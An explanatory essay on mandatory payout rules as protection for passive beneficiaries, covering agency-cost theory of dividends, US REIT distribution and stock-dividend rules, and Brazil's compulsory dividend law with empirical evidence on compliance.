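# Mandatory payout rules as protection for people who live off wealth that others manage

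## What a mandatory payout rule is and what it is meant to prevent

A mandatory payout rule is a law, contract or stated policy that requires whoever manages a pool of wealth to pay a set share of its income or value to the people entitled to it. American real estate investment trusts, for example, must distribute at least 90% of their taxable income. Many Brazilian companies, American private foundations and family trusts also have payout rules. The wealth may be a portfolio of buildings, a company, an endowment or a country's oil savings. In each case a steward, such as a director, trustee, fund manager, legislature or conceivably an AI system, controls the wealth day to day. The passive beneficiary has a right to the returns but takes no part in managing the wealth.

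This split makes it hard for beneficiaries to tell whether their wealth is being used well. Suppose a company earns $10 million and its directors keep all of it. They may be building a plant that will double profits, or they may be paying for a grander headquarters or rescuing another business that one of them owns. These look much the same from outside, because in each case the shareholders receive no cheque and the directors write in the annual report that they are investing for the future. Economists call the bad cases diversion, meaning that the steward uses the wealth for purposes the beneficiaries did not choose. Diversion ranges from theft to expansion that the steward sincerely believes in but the owners would have refused. Waiting for results is only limited help, since a good investment can also take ten years to pay off.

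The legal scholar Frank Easterbrook pointed out in *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare* (1984) that when a company has thousands of investors, none of them has much incentive to oversee the managers. For example, if a shareholder who owns one ten-thousandth of a company spent $1,000 on an inquiry that stopped $2 million of waste, her share of the saving would be only $200. Going to court over a withheld dividend is no easier, at least in the United States, where judges leave dividends to the directors' discretion, as the legal scholar Zohar Goshen notes in *Shareholder Dividend Options* (1995).

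Under a payout rule, beneficiaries don't have to judge why the steward wants to keep the money. They only have to check that the payment came and was the right size, which people with no knowledge of the business can often do. The drawback is that the rule restricts an honest steward who wants to build a promising plant as much as one who wants a lavish headquarters. *Mandatory dividend rules* (Martins and Novaes, 2012) describes the same tradeoff: compulsory dividends make it harder for controlling shareholders to divert assets, but they also leave the firm less of its own money to invest, so some valuable projects may go unbuilt.

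### The parts of a rule

Any payout rule has five parts, and two rules with the same headline percentage can differ in all the others.

- The payout base is the quantity to which the percentage applies, such as taxable income, accounting profit or the market value of the assets.
- The rate is the percentage itself.
- The payee is whoever receives the money. This is normally the beneficiary, but it can be a charity or every resident of a state.
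- The enforcer is the body that can impose a cost when the steward breaks the rule: a tax authority that withdraws an exemption, a court that orders payment, voters who throw out a government.
- The ways out are the lawful means of paying less, for instance an exemption for firms in difficulty, payment in new shares where the beneficiary expected cash, or an amendment that the steward has the votes to pass.

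The base, meaning the amount the percentage applies to, probably deserves more attention than the rate, though the rate gets most of the attention because it is easy to quote. A steward who can halve the base by choosing how to calculate it can in effect turn a 50% rule into a 25% rule without changing its wording.

Payout rules also differ in whether they set a floor, the least the steward must pay out, or a ceiling, the most anyone may withdraw. A floor is meant to protect beneficiaries from a steward who keeps too much. A ceiling is meant to protect later beneficiaries, who cannot yet object if the present generation spends the capital. Norway's guideline, which ties government spending from the oil fund to the fund's expected real return (now put at 3%), is of this second type. The two are easy to confuse because both are expressed as a percentage of a fund, but neither protects against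 the opposite fault. A ceiling allows a steward to pay out nothing, and a floor can use up the capital. If the assets earn 3% a year and the rule requires a payment of 5% of their value, the fund shrinks by 2% a year and loses half its value in about 34 years. A careful designer might want both a floor and a ceiling, with a gap between them for judgement.

### Why stewards keep cash, and what paying out does about it

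The economic case for a minimum payout comes mostly from research on company dividends. That research began with the puzzle of why companies pay dividends at all, since shareholders often owe tax on them and the company may then have to raise new money from the same public.

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that paying out cash takes money away from managers who would otherwise waste it. He focused on free cash flow, the cash left over once a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs, with future returns discounted at the cost of capital. By definition, the firm has no good use for this money, so shareholders would do better to have it back. But managers have reasons to keep it. Growth puts more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms that reward middle managers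 with promotions also need growth to create new posts. Keeping cash also lets managers fund projects without explaining them to a lender or an underwriter.

Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the companies accumulated cash just as falling consumption and rising exploration costs meant the industry ought to shrink. The ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984, 28% of the total for the top 200 firms in one business survey. Managers spent heavily on looking for more oil, and Jensen cites estimates that each dollar spent this way bought future cash flows worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. Managers also bought businesses they did not know how to run. Mobil acquired a retailer, and Exxon acquired a maker of office equipment. Takeovers, or the threat of them, forced Phillips and Unocal to restructure,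 and Arco did so voluntarily. The three companies bought back between 25% and 53% of their shares and cut capital spending, and their stockholders gained 20 to 35% of market value.

This is good evidence that one industry overinvested, but weaker evidence for a general law. Jensen chose the industry where his theory should fit best, and he says the effect matters most in firms with large cash flows and poor growth prospects, and much less in fast-growing firms with no spare cash. The share price gains could also have other sources, notably the tax deduction for interest when a company replaces shares with debt. Jensen grants that tax explains some of the price movements but argues that it cannot explain all of them, since prices also rose when companies exchanged securities with no tax effect. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025), a review of later research,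 credits his analysis with having "radically transformed" how economists understand payout.

Jensen's article compares two ways a board can promise to pay shareholders. A board can announce a permanently higher dividend, but this promise is weak because the board can cut the dividend later and suffer only a fall in the share price. If the company instead borrows and hands the proceeds to shareholders, it must pay interest or face its creditors in bankruptcy court. Debt is in effect a payout rule with a strong enforcer. Because the contract fixes the sum in advance, the company can't reduce what it owes by manipulating its accounts, but a bad year can bankrupt a sound company. A minimum payout set as a share of income avoids that danger, because nothing is due in a year without income. However, the amount owed then depends on the steward's own books.

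Easterbrook gave a different reason for paying out in a second article of 1984, *Two Agency-Cost Explanations of Dividends*. His argument applies even when managers have no surplus cash. A firm that distributes its earnings and still wants to build something must raise the money from outside investors, who have more reason to inspect the firm closely than its scattered existing shareholders do. The underwriters who sell the new shares inspect it too. Existing shareholders benefit from this scrutiny without having to organise it, which helps explain why firms pay dividends while raising new capital. In *The New Capitalists* (1961), the lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler had already proposed a stronger version, in which corporations would pay out 100% of their earnings and so have to compete in the market for every dollar of new capital.

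The two arguments apply to different firms. Easterbrook's inspection happens only when a firm raises new capital, which a growing firm must do. A mature firm with little to build can pay its dividend, run on what remains, and never raise capital again. In that case, the benefit of payout is the one Jensen described: managers no longer have the cash.

Harry DeAngelo, Linda DeAngelo and René Stulz calculated in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* (2004) that the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers in the United States would have held $1.8 trillion in cash in 2002, or 51% of their total assets, if they had never paid dividends. The firms actually held $160 billion, or 6%. The calculation shows how much cash managers would have controlled, with no additional monitoring and no better investments to put it in, but not what they would have done with it.

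*Dividend Policy inside the Firm* (Desai, Foley and Hines, 2002) found that the foreign affiliates of American multinationals pay dividends to their parent companies under policies that resemble those of public companies with dispersed shareholders. These payments convey nothing to public markets, so they are hard to explain by the rival account that dividends are mainly a costly way for managers to signal to the stock market that they expect good earnings. Control over distant managers is a natural explanation, though tax planning also shapes when multinationals bring money home.

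### Do dividends come from strong rights or make up for weak ones?

*Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2000) compares two explanations for why companies pay dividends when managers would rather keep the money. In the "outcome model", minority shareholders use their legal powers to make insiders pay, by voting, suing or selling to a hostile bidder. In the "substitute model", dividends take the place of legal protection. Insiders who hope to sell more shares later pay dividends now to build a reputation for treating shareholders well, and they need that reputation most where the law gives outside shareholders little protection.

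The models make opposite predictions. If dividends are an outcome of shareholder protection, payouts should be higher in countries that protect minority shareholders well, but if they are a substitute for it, payouts should be higher where protection is poor. Across some 4,000 companies in 33 countries, La Porta and colleagues found higher payouts where protection was strong, as the outcome model predicts. They also found that in those countries, fast-growing firms paid less than slow-growing ones, as one would expect if shareholders trust that they can get the money later. Where protection was weak, shareholders seemed to take whatever they could get, whether or not the firm had good uses for the cash.

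It is still a comparison between countries, which differ in many ways besides their company law. Fidrmuc and Jacob (2008), in *A Cultural Explanation for the Agency Model of Dividends*, looked at 6,982 firms in 41 countries and found that payouts were higher in societies that score high on individualism and low on deference to hierarchy and discomfort with uncertainty. These measures predicted dividends better than the origin of a country's legal system did. With only a few dozen countries, whose cultural and legal histories are closely linked, statistics of this kind seem unlikely to separate the effects of culture and law cleanly.

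Still, if the outcome model is even roughly right, legislators have most reason to impose a mandatory floor where shareholders cannot extract dividends by themselves. But shareholders there are weak partly because courts and regulators do little for them, and a compulsory dividend also has to be enforced. The best hope is that a court can apply a fixed percentage more easily than it can decide whether directors acted fairly. A judge who could never decide if a merger was honest may be able to tell that a company paid 10% when the statute required 25%.

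### The arithmetic of payout against diversion

Suppose a fund earns 10% a year and the steward diverts 4 points of that through inflated fees and contracts with friends. The owner's wealth in the fund then grows by 6% a year. For each dollar the steward pays out, the owner loses 6 cents a year of growth inside the fund and gains whatever the dollar earns elsewhere. A required payout therefore helps the owner whenever she can earn more than 6% outside the fund.

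The owner does not need to match the steward's 10% to gain from a payout. If she can earn 8%, each dollar moved out of the fund earns 2 cents less in total, but she gets 2 cents more because the steward loses 4. She can therefore be better off leaving a skilled but greedy steward, even though the assets earn less afterwards. Tax raises the return she needs. If it takes 20% of each payment, and she would never have owed that tax on money left in the fund, she must earn 7.5% outside to break even.

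The example assumes that the amount the steward diverts is proportional to the size of the fund. If the steward instead takes a flat 4 every year, and the owner withdraws 10 and invests it at 8%, the remaining 90 earns 9, of which she keeps 5. With the 0.8 from outside she has 5.8, less than the 6 she started with. Under proportional diversion, the same withdrawal gives her 5.4 plus 0.8, or 6.2. So a payout floor helps against stewards who take more when they control more, the type Jensen had in mind, but can hurt when the steward takes a fixed amount.

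If the original fund must pay out at least 90% of its reported income, the steward can still take 4 of the 10 that the assets earn by recording it as "expenses". Reported income is then 6, and the steward satisfies the rule by paying the owner 5.4, which is 54% of what the assets earned. If the steward diverts 5 instead, reported income falls to 5, and a payment of 4.5 satisfies the rule.

The floor keeps the pool from which the steward takes smaller. With no payout, the fund grows at 6% a year and reaches about 321 after twenty years, when the steward's 4% is nearly 13 a year. Under the 90% floor, the fund keeps only 0.6 of every 6 in reported profit and reaches about 113, so the steward's 4% is about 4.5 a year. Over the twenty years, the steward's total take falls from roughly 147 to 85. An owner who reinvests her payments at 8% ends with a total of about 371, compared with 321 if everything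 had stayed in the fund.

A minimum payout based on reported profit therefore limits only what the steward can do with money after it has been counted as profit. It stops bad acquisitions funded from reported profits by removing the cash. It does not prevent padded contracts or excessive salaries, which are deducted before profit is calculated. The oil companies spent money in both ways. They bought retailers with earnings they had already reported, and any exploration spending they booked as an expense reduced their reported profit.

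One response is to set the payout as a share of the fund's market value instead of its income. At 5% a year, a fund of 100 pays out 5 whether the steward reports income of 6 or 2. This works tolerably for listed shares and bonds, whose prices anyone can look up. For a private company or a building that has not been sold in decades, someone has to estimate the value, usually the steward or a person the steward picks.

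## Real estate investment trusts: payout in exchange for a tax exemption

A real estate investment trust (REIT) is a company that pools many shareholders' money to own rental buildings or mortgages. Under US tax law, a REIT that distributes at least 90% of its taxable income as dividends can deduct those dividends, so it owes corporate tax only on the income it keeps. An ordinary company can't deduct dividends, so it pays tax on its whole profit, and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends. The difference matters most to shareholders who owe no tax themselves. At today's corporate rate of 21%, a pension fund that owned all of an ordinary company earning $100 could receive at most $79, but it could receive the full $100 from a REIT.

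A property company can decline these terms, stay an ordinary corporation, keep all its earnings and pay the tax. Many companies have instead gone to some trouble to qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Real Estate Investment Trusts (REITs) and the Foreign Investment in Real Property* (2016) describes how a growing number of corporations moved their buildings into separate trusts until Congress restricted the practice in 2015. By then REITs owned an estimated $1.8 trillion of real estate, including prisons, billboards and cell towers. Nareit, the industry's trade association, estimates that about 170 million Americans live in households that own REIT shares, directly or through funds.

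### Why Congress tied the exemption to payout

Property trusts existed before the exemption. The Supreme Court held in 1911 that they fell outside the new corporate tax, and in 1935 that they owed it. The 1935 ruling also applied to funds that held shares and bonds, much like today's mutual funds. Those funds asked Congress for relief and got it. Property trusts were mostly losing money in the Depression, so the tax cost them little and they did not ask for relief. Most eventually closed, and the survivors went to Congress in 1955.

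The Senate Finance Committee's *Real Estate Investment Trusts* (1956) sets out the reasoning behind the bill they obtained. Share and bond funds that distributed at least 90% of their ordinary income already counted as "conduits of income" and paid tax only on what they kept. The committee wanted the same treatment for property trusts, so that people who owned part of an office block through a trust would face the same tax as direct owners. It argued that pooling gives small investors a spread of risks, expert advice and a share in projects they could not finance alone. It also cited complaints across the country about a shortage of private money for houses, offices, factories and hotels.

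The payout condition follows from the conduit idea. Someone who owns a building directly owes tax on the rent every year. If a trust could collect the rent tax-free and keep it, its shareholders could postpone their own tax. So the trust had to distribute the income or pay corporate tax on it, which in 1956 took 52% of a large company's marginal profit. None of the committee's stated reasons concerns managers who hoard cash or spend it on themselves, so any protection the rule gives against them is a by-product of tax policy.

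Levy, Gianou and Jones (2016), in *Modern REITs and the Corporate Tax*, offer a rationale closer to agency theory. They read the corporate tax as a response to companies that used retained earnings to buy rivals and build monopolies, so a company that must distribute its earnings should never have been subject to it. They are tax lawyers arguing that Congress should extend the regime to other assets, and their argument is about the purpose of the corporate tax, not what the 1956 committee intended.

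President Eisenhower vetoed the 1956 bill, objecting that share funds receive income from companies that have already paid corporate tax, whereas rent would escape the tax entirely. He also feared that an exemption meant for a few trusts would spread to many other property companies, which seems fairly prescient given the later rush to qualify. Another attempt failed in 1958. In 1960 Congress attached the measure to a bill on cigar taxes, the Treasury dropped its opposition after the official who had led it resigned, and Eisenhower signed the bill.

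In 1960 a trust had to pay out 90% of its taxable income. A 1976 act raised the rate to 95% for tax years from 1980, and Nareit's *REIT Modernization Act of 1999* records the return to 90% under the act of that name. The return to 90% doubled the share of taxable income that a trust could keep, from 5% to 10%.

Congress also required dispersed ownership. A trust must have at least 100 shareholders, and five or fewer individuals may not own more than half of it. Congress wanted to reserve the exemption for trusts that really pool many investors' money, but the rule also excludes most of the large private owners who would have the strongest reason to watch the managers. Congress later loosened the ownership limit by counting a pension fund as many owners.

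### What the 90% applies to

Under the U.S. Internal Revenue Code, the payout base is the trust's taxable income before it deducts dividends, excluding net capital gains. If a trust sells a building for more than it paid, it can keep the gain and pay corporate tax on it. The shareholders then report the gain as their own income and take a credit for the tax the trust paid.

A trust with taxable income of 100 and no capital gains must distribute 90. If it keeps the other 10, it owes 21% of that, or 2.1, and has 7.9 left to invest. Levy and colleagues note that most trusts aim to distribute all of their taxable income and so owe no corporate tax. In an ordinary year, then, the tax on retained income drives payout rather than the 90% floor. If Congress cut the requirement to 85%, a trust that already distributes everything would still have the same tax reason to do so.

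Taxable income can be much smaller than the cash a trust collects, mainly because of depreciation, a yearly deduction for wear on its buildings that requires no cash spending. Suppose the trust collects 160 in cash after running costs and deducts 60 of depreciation. Its taxable income is 100, and the required dividend of 90 is only 56% of its cash flow. The steward can hold back 70, of which 60 is untaxed. Some of this money replaces worn roofs and lifts, which is the purpose of the deduction. But a well-placed building often holds its value for decades while its owner deducts its cost, and in that case much of the 60 is available for the steward to invest.

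Trusts can also distribute more than their taxable income. The part of a distribution that exceeds the trust's earnings counts as a return of capital. A shareholder owes no tax on it at first, but she subtracts it from the recorded cost of her shares, so more of the price is taxable when she sells.

A trust can also have less cash than it must distribute, because it cannot deduct repayments of loan principal. Consider an older trust that collects 120 and has only 20 of depreciation left to deduct. Its taxable income is again 100, and it must distribute 90. If it must also repay 40 of principal that year, it has only 80 left, 10 less than the required payout. It must then borrow again, sell assets or raise money from new shareholders.

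Congress has eased this problem for certain kinds of income that arrive without cash, such as the gain a trust records when a lender forgives part of its debt. When this income exceeds 5% of taxable income, the trust can subtract the excess from the required dividend. If 15 of the 100 in taxable income is forgiven debt, the excess is 10 and the required dividend falls from 90 to 80. The trust still owes corporate tax on whatever it keeps.

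Basing the minimum dividend on taxable income also makes it fall by a larger percentage than rent does. If the first trust's tenants stop paying and its cash drops from 160 to 100, depreciation stays at 60 and taxable income falls to 40. The required dividend then falls by 60%, from 90 to 36, while cash falls by less than 38%. Many trusts cut or suspended their dividends in 2008–09 and again in 2020. A trust could do so without breaking the rule if its taxable income had shrunk or it had been paying more than the minimum. Retirees who relied on these dividends were promised only a share of taxable income, so the amount they received could fall.

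### When a trust pays late or too little

A trust can count some dividends paid after the year ends towards that year's 90%. To discourage delay, the U.S. Code's *Excise tax on undistributed income of real estate investment trusts* separately requires the trust to distribute 85% of its ordinary income and 95% of its capital gain for each calendar year within that year, and taxes any shortfall at 4%. A dividend declared in the last three months of the year and paid in January counts as paid in December. Suppose a trust earns ordinary income of 100 and pays out 60 in time and the other 40 the following spring. It falls 25 short of the required 85 and owes 1 in tax. The tax works much like interest on a late payment, and a trust that needs the cash for a few months may find it cheap.

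Failing the 90% test itself costs far more. The trust rules then cease to apply for that year, and unless the company qualifies for some relief, it owes ordinary corporate tax on its whole income. A trust with income of 100 owes 2.1 in corporate tax if it distributes 90, but 21 if it distributes 89 and gets no relief. Few stewards would choose to pay an extra 18.9 in tax to retain 1 more. The statute lets the Treasury waive the requirement only for a trust that fell short because of dividends it had already paid to satisfy the excise tax.

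Shareholders do not have to sue anyone for this to work, which is a great advantage for people who would never sue. But the tax code gives them no claim to the missing dividend, and the extra tax comes out of their own trust. The penalty deters the managers only because a loss of that size would lower the share price and they might lose their jobs. The penalty also depends on the corporate tax rate, which has nothing to do with payout. When the rate was 35%, withholding that last dollar would have cost 31.5. Congress reduced the penalty by 40% when it cut the rate to 21%, without changing the payout rule.

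### Fees and subsidiaries

In the early decades, trusts had little choice but to rely on outsiders. The 1956 bill disqualified the rent from any building that the trust itself maintained or operated, because the committee wanted to exempt passive investment and leave active business under the corporate tax. Congress did not let trusts provide customary services such as heat and rubbish collection to their tenants until 1986. Many trusts now employ their own managers, but others still pay an outside firm to run the whole business, often for a fee that rises with the size of the trust.

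The trust deducts this fee when it calculates its taxable income, so an inflated fee lowers the required payout, as any other padded expense does. Each extra dollar of fees reduces the required dividend by 90 cents.

Tax law regulates some of the prices a trust pays and charges, but only to protect the Treasury. Since the 1999 act a trust has been able to own a taxable subsidiary, an ordinary company that can do kinds of business closed to the trust itself. This gives the trust a reason to shift profit from the subsidiary, which pays corporate tax, to itself, which mostly does not. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found some evidence of this in rents above the market rate. A 100% tax now applies to several such arrangements, including excessive interest that a subsidiary pays to its trust and underpriced services that it sells to the trust. All of these raise the trust's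 income. An inflated fee to an outside manager lowers it, and these taxes do not cover such fees. The tax authority could disallow a deduction for a payment that was not a genuine business expense, but it has little revenue at stake because the manager normally owes tax on the fee.

A trust can also keep money in the subsidiary. The subsidiary pays corporate tax on its profits, but the 90% rule does not apply to them until the subsidiary distributes them to the trust. Congress caps the share of a trust's assets that such subsidiaries can make up, and the cap has moved between 20% and 25% over the past decade.

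Other rules restrict a trust's managers more directly than the payout floor does. At least 75% of a trust's assets must be real estate, cash or government securities. Outside its taxable subsidiaries, a trust generally cannot hold more than 10% of another company's securities or put more than 5% of its assets into one company. A purchase like an oil company's takeover of a retailer, one of Jensen's examples of waste, would conflict with these limits. Because REIT managers have to stick to property anyway, it is hard to know how much the payout floor contributes to their doing so.

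### Growth through new shares

A trust that distributes its taxable income must find other money to buy another building. It can use the cash that depreciation deductions keep out of taxable income, but beyond that, according to Levy and colleagues, many trusts depend on periodic sales of new shares or debt. Easterbrook expected dividends to do the most good in this situation, because managers must keep returning to investors who can refuse them.

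Whether refusal protects the existing shareholders depends on the price of the new shares. Suppose a trust has 100 shares and property worth 1,000, or 10 a share. If it sells 20 new shares at 12 each, it has assets of 1,240, or 10.33 a share. If it can get only 8 each, it has 1,160, or 9.67 a share. The existing shareholders have then lost 3% of the assets behind their shares to the new shareholders, and unless the building bought with the money is a bargain, they would have been better off if the trust had stayed the same size.

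An outside manager may favor the sale at 8 even though it costs the old shareholders 33 in asset value, because a fee of 1.5% of the trust's assets would add 2.4 a year to the manager's income. The new buyers have no reason to object, since they get the discount. A payout floor therefore stops the steward from growing quietly on retained profit, but it does not remove the motive to grow, and outside capital can finance a bad expansion if the share price is low enough.

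### Dividends paid in shares

In a crisis, investors are least willing to buy new shares and trusts most want to keep their cash. Since 2008 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has published rules that let trusts pay most of the required minimum in their own shares.

A company that gives every shareholder a few more shares usually hasn't paid a taxable dividend, so the distribution would not count towards the 90%. The tax code makes an exception where shareholders can choose between shares and cash. The IRS's *Revenue Procedure 2008-68* (2008) allowed a trust to offer this choice and still cap the total cash at 10% of the dividend. If shareholders ask for more cash than the cap allows, the trust divides the capped amount among those who asked for cash and pays them the rest in shares at a recent market price. The law firm Goodwin's *IRS Issues Guidance on Taxable Stock Dividends* (2008)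 gives the example of a 50-cent dividend under a 10% cap. If every shareholder asks for cash, each gets 5 cents in cash and 45 cents' worth of shares.

The whole 50 cents is a dividend for tax purposes. The trust deducts all of it, and a shareholder taxed at 30% owes 15 cents after receiving 5 in cash. If everyone receives the same mix of cash and shares, everyone owns the same fraction of the trust as before, so the new shares give them nothing they did not already own. The trust has kept nine-tenths of the money. Someone who needs cash can sell the new shares, but she may have to sell in a falling market, and she ends up with a smaller stake.

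When a trust caps the cash portion of a dividend, shareholders who ask for cash receive more cash if others ask for shares. Suppose a trust declares a dividend of 100 with a 20% cash cap. If the holders of half the shares ask only for cash and the rest ask only for shares, the first group receives all 20 in cash, which is 40% of its dividend of 50.

The table gives the smallest cash share that each round of guidance allowed, and the effect on a trust with taxable income of 100 that declares the minimum dividend of 90.

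| Dividends covered | IRS guidance | Cash minimum | Least cash paid on taxable income of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2008 rule | Rulings for individual trusts | 20% | 18 |
| Declared January 2008 to December 2012, for tax years ending by December 2011 | Revenue Procedures 2008-68, 2009-15 and 2010-12 | 10% | 9 |
| After the crisis rule lapsed, to August 2017 | Rulings for individual trusts | 20% | 18 |
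| From 11 August 2017, except as below | Revenue Procedure 2017-45 | 20% | 18 |
| 1 April to 31 December 2020 | Revenue Procedure 2020-19 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 November 2021 to 30 June 2022 | Revenue Procedure 2021-53 | 10% | 9 |

The law firm Hunton's *IRS Issues New Cash/Stock Dividend Guidance for REITs* describes the earlier rulings and their 20% threshold, and Nareit (2009) reported the extension to 2012. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2017-45* (2017) made the practice a standing rule, and the accounting firm KPMG (2021) described the most recent reduction. The 2008 rule covered only trusts whose shares traded on a securities market, while the 2017 rule covers any trust that must file reports with the American securities regulator, including some with no exchange listing. Many unlisted trusts may still be unable to use the 2017 rule because it requires them to value the new shares at a market price.

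Depreciation and share dividends together can reduce the required cash payout to far below the headline 90%. In the second half of 2020, the trust with cash flow of 160 and taxable income of 100 could have satisfied the law by paying out 9 in cash, less than 6% of its cash flow.

There is a reasonable defence of these cuts. A trust that must find cash during a credit crisis may have to sell buildings at distressed prices, and its shareholders bear the loss. In 2020 some mortgage trusts in particular were short of cash, according to the law firm Sidley's *COVID-19 IRS Provides Temporary Liquidity Relief to Real Estate Investment Trusts* (2020). The IRS lowered the minimum to help trusts conserve capital, according to its notice, reprinted in Tax Notes' *IRS Lowers Cash Limitation Percentage for REITs, RICS* (2020). Each cut to 10% also had an end date, after which the minimum went back up.

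But a share dividend differs from the share sales that a growing trust normally relies on. In a sale, investors evaluate the trust and decide whether to buy. A share dividend makes existing shareholders reinvest most of their payout at a price they did not negotiate, without the approval of any underwriter or new investor. Many trusts also run voluntary reinvestment plans, but the cap on cash makes reinvestment compulsory.

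The statute's 90% payout requirement stayed the same throughout, and Congress did not vote on any of these changes. Nareit, the trusts' trade association, reports that it made several requests before the standing rule of 2017, asked for the 10% minimum when the pandemic began and asked again in 2021 (Nareit 2021). The IRS had little reason to refuse, since shareholders owe tax on a dividend whether it is paid in shares or in cash.

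## Brazil's compulsory dividend for ordinary companies

Since 1976, Brazilian company law has obliged ordinary companies to pay part of each year's profit to their shareholders. A REIT, by contrast, accepts its payout floor in return for a tax exemption and can give up both.

Many listed Brazilian companies have a controlling shareholder, often a family, and many outside investors who hold non-voting preferred shares. A controller who owns 45% of all the shares receives 45 of every 100 reais the company pays in dividends, but she decides how to use all 100 if the company keeps the money. The compulsory dividend is meant to limit what she can do with the outsiders' 55.

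### How the law sets the dividend

Brazil's securities regulator, the CVM (2018), says the 1976 law protects dividends more than the 1940 law did, partly because it limits companies' ability to keep profits without justification.

Each company's bylaws set the dividend it must pay, as a percentage of profit or of share capital or by some other formula. The formula must be precise enough that managers and majority shareholders can't adjust it at will. If the bylaws don't mention dividends, shareholders are entitled to half of adjusted profit. If the shareholders of such a company later vote to add a dividend clause, it must set the dividend at 25% of adjusted profit or more.

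The law lets companies promise less than this 25% in some cases, although the figure is often called Brazil's legal minimum. A 2001 reform let companies choose a lower share when they first sell stock to the public, according to Martins (2010), *Leis de dividendo mínimo obrigatório protegem acionistas minoritários?*, the master's thesis that preceded his article with Novaes. A company that is already listed can also go lower, but only if every voting shareholder agrees and the company offers to buy out preferred shareholders who object. Of 313 listed nonfinancial companies, only 5 promised less than 25%, while 276 promised exactly 25% and 32 promised more.

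The payout base is the year's net profit after past losses, minus a compulsory contribution to a "legal reserve". On a profit of 100 with no past losses, the company puts 5 into the reserve and applies its percentage to the other 95. The dividend is then 23.75 at the usual 25%, or 47.50 if the bylaws don't set a percentage. If the company has past losses of 40, it puts 3 into the reserve, which leaves a base of 57 and a dividend of 14.25 at 25%.

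The law also lets companies pay less, or pay later, if they are private or in financial difficulty, according to the text published by the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house. Localiza, a listed car-rental company, describes the waiver for financial difficulty on its investor pages.

| Ground for paying less | Condition | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reserve | 5% of profit each year until the reserve reaches 20% of share capital | The company keeps it to absorb losses or increase its capital |
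| Contingency reserve | A probable future loss whose size the company can estimate | It returns to the payout base if the reason for the reserve passes |
| Unrealised profit | The dividend exceeds the profit the company has actually realised | The company adds it to the first dividend after realising the profit |
| Agreement of shareholders | No shareholder at the meeting objects; most listed companies cannot use this | The company keeps it |
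| Financial difficulty | Management tells the annual meeting that the dividend is incompatible with the company's finances | It goes into a special reserve, and the company still owes it unless later losses use it up |

The waiver for financial difficulty is the most open to abuse. The law sets no test, such as a debt ratio, for when a dividend is incompatible with a company's finances. Managers make that judgement, and the controlling shareholder has usually chosen them. If the company has a fiscal council, which shareholders can elect to check the accounts, the council must give an opinion, and management must explain its reasons to the CVM. The waiver only postpones the dividend, however, whereas REIT shareholders who received new shares in 2009 or 2020 had no further claim to the cash.

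Companies can also hold profit in reserves for expansion, but only profit above the compulsory dividend. The law firm BMA describes withholding the compulsory dividend as exceptional and says most disagreements concern the remaining profit, which minority shareholders want paid out and controllers want to reinvest. To retain this profit, a company needs a clause in its bylaws or a shareholder-approved capital budget, which normally covers no more than five years. Most profit reserves together cannot exceed the company's share capital, but a company that reaches this limit can convert the excess into share capital and still keep the cash.

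One penalty falls directly on the controller. Preferred shares gain votes if the company fails to pay the dividends due on them for three years in a row, or for a shorter period set in the bylaws, according to Brazil Capital Market's *Mandatory Dividends in Brazil* (2014), an unsigned blog post. Suppose a company has 50 voting and 50 preferred shares, and the controller owns 30 of the voting ones. Her share of the votes would fall from 60% to 30% if the preferred shares could vote too. This penalty is much better aimed than the tax on a REIT, which comes out of the shareholders' own money, but it is slow, and a controller seems able to avoid it by paying in the third year.

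### A remedy for weak shareholder rights

In *Law and Finance* (1998), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes, Shleifer and Vishny compared shareholder protection across 49 countries and found it weakest where company law descends from the French civil code. They interpreted compulsory dividends as some of these countries' remedy for weak shareholder rights. On that view, legislators were trying to require by law the dividends that the same economists later attributed to strong shareholder rights.

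Laws that require companies to pay dividends are rare. Vancin and Kirch (2020), in *Mandatory dividend and corporate investment*, list Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Greece and Venezuela, which all have legal systems of French origin. They expect the rule to also strengthen the stock market by guaranteeing investors some return.

According to Martins, La Porta and colleagues doubted that mandatory dividend rules did much good, because loopholes made them irrelevant in practice. Martins set out to test whether that was true in Brazil.

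### How many companies paid less than they promised

Martins compared the dividends of nonfinancial companies listed in São Paulo between 2005 and 2009 with the percentage in their bylaws. In an average year, 35 of 83 companies (42%) paid a smaller share of net profit than their bylaws specified. The other 48 paid more, and 40 of those exceeded the required percentage by over a fifth. Galvão, Santos and Araújo (2018) similarly found that from 2002 to 2013 most companies set the minimum at 25% but paid more than that when they distributed anything.

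The 42% is a shaky measure of evasion. Martins used net profit before the legal adjustments, so a company that paid exactly 25% of its adjusted profit, or 23.75% of net profit, counts as having paid too little. The Brazil Capital Market post attributes the whole shortfall to this effect, but the legal reserve can't explain why a company would pay 10%. The figure also leaves out companies that paid no dividend. According to the same post, the published article found that 21% of profitable companies paid nothing in an average year. The two errors work in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

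Martins searched the CVM's published disciplinary cases and found none that challenged the dividends of companies in his sample. He concluded that the companies were acting within the law. That is a reasonable guess, but he would also have found no cases if the CVM rarely checked.

### Did companies keep the money to invest?

A company that avoids the dividend might be protecting a good project, or its controller might want the cash for herself. To tell these cases apart, Martins used a finding by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. American companies that pay no dividends usually invest more than those that do, and the gap closes in a recession. The natural explanation is that the non-payers were saving for projects, many of which became unattractive in the recession.

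If Brazilian companies skipped dividends for the same reason, non-payers should have invested more than payers before the financial crisis reached Brazil at the end of 2008, and the gap should then have closed. If controllers were diverting the money, Martins expected no systematic difference in investment in either period. He looked only at profitable companies and dropped the largest quarter, which pay dividends more often and which analysts follow more closely.

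In 2008 the non-payers' fixed assets grew by about 7% a quarter, against 8% for the payers. After Martins allowed for size, debt, industry and other differences, the gap was close to zero. In 2009 the non-payers invested 2.8 percentage points more than the payers. This is nearly the reverse of the American pattern, and he took it as evidence against the idea that companies had skipped dividends to fund projects.

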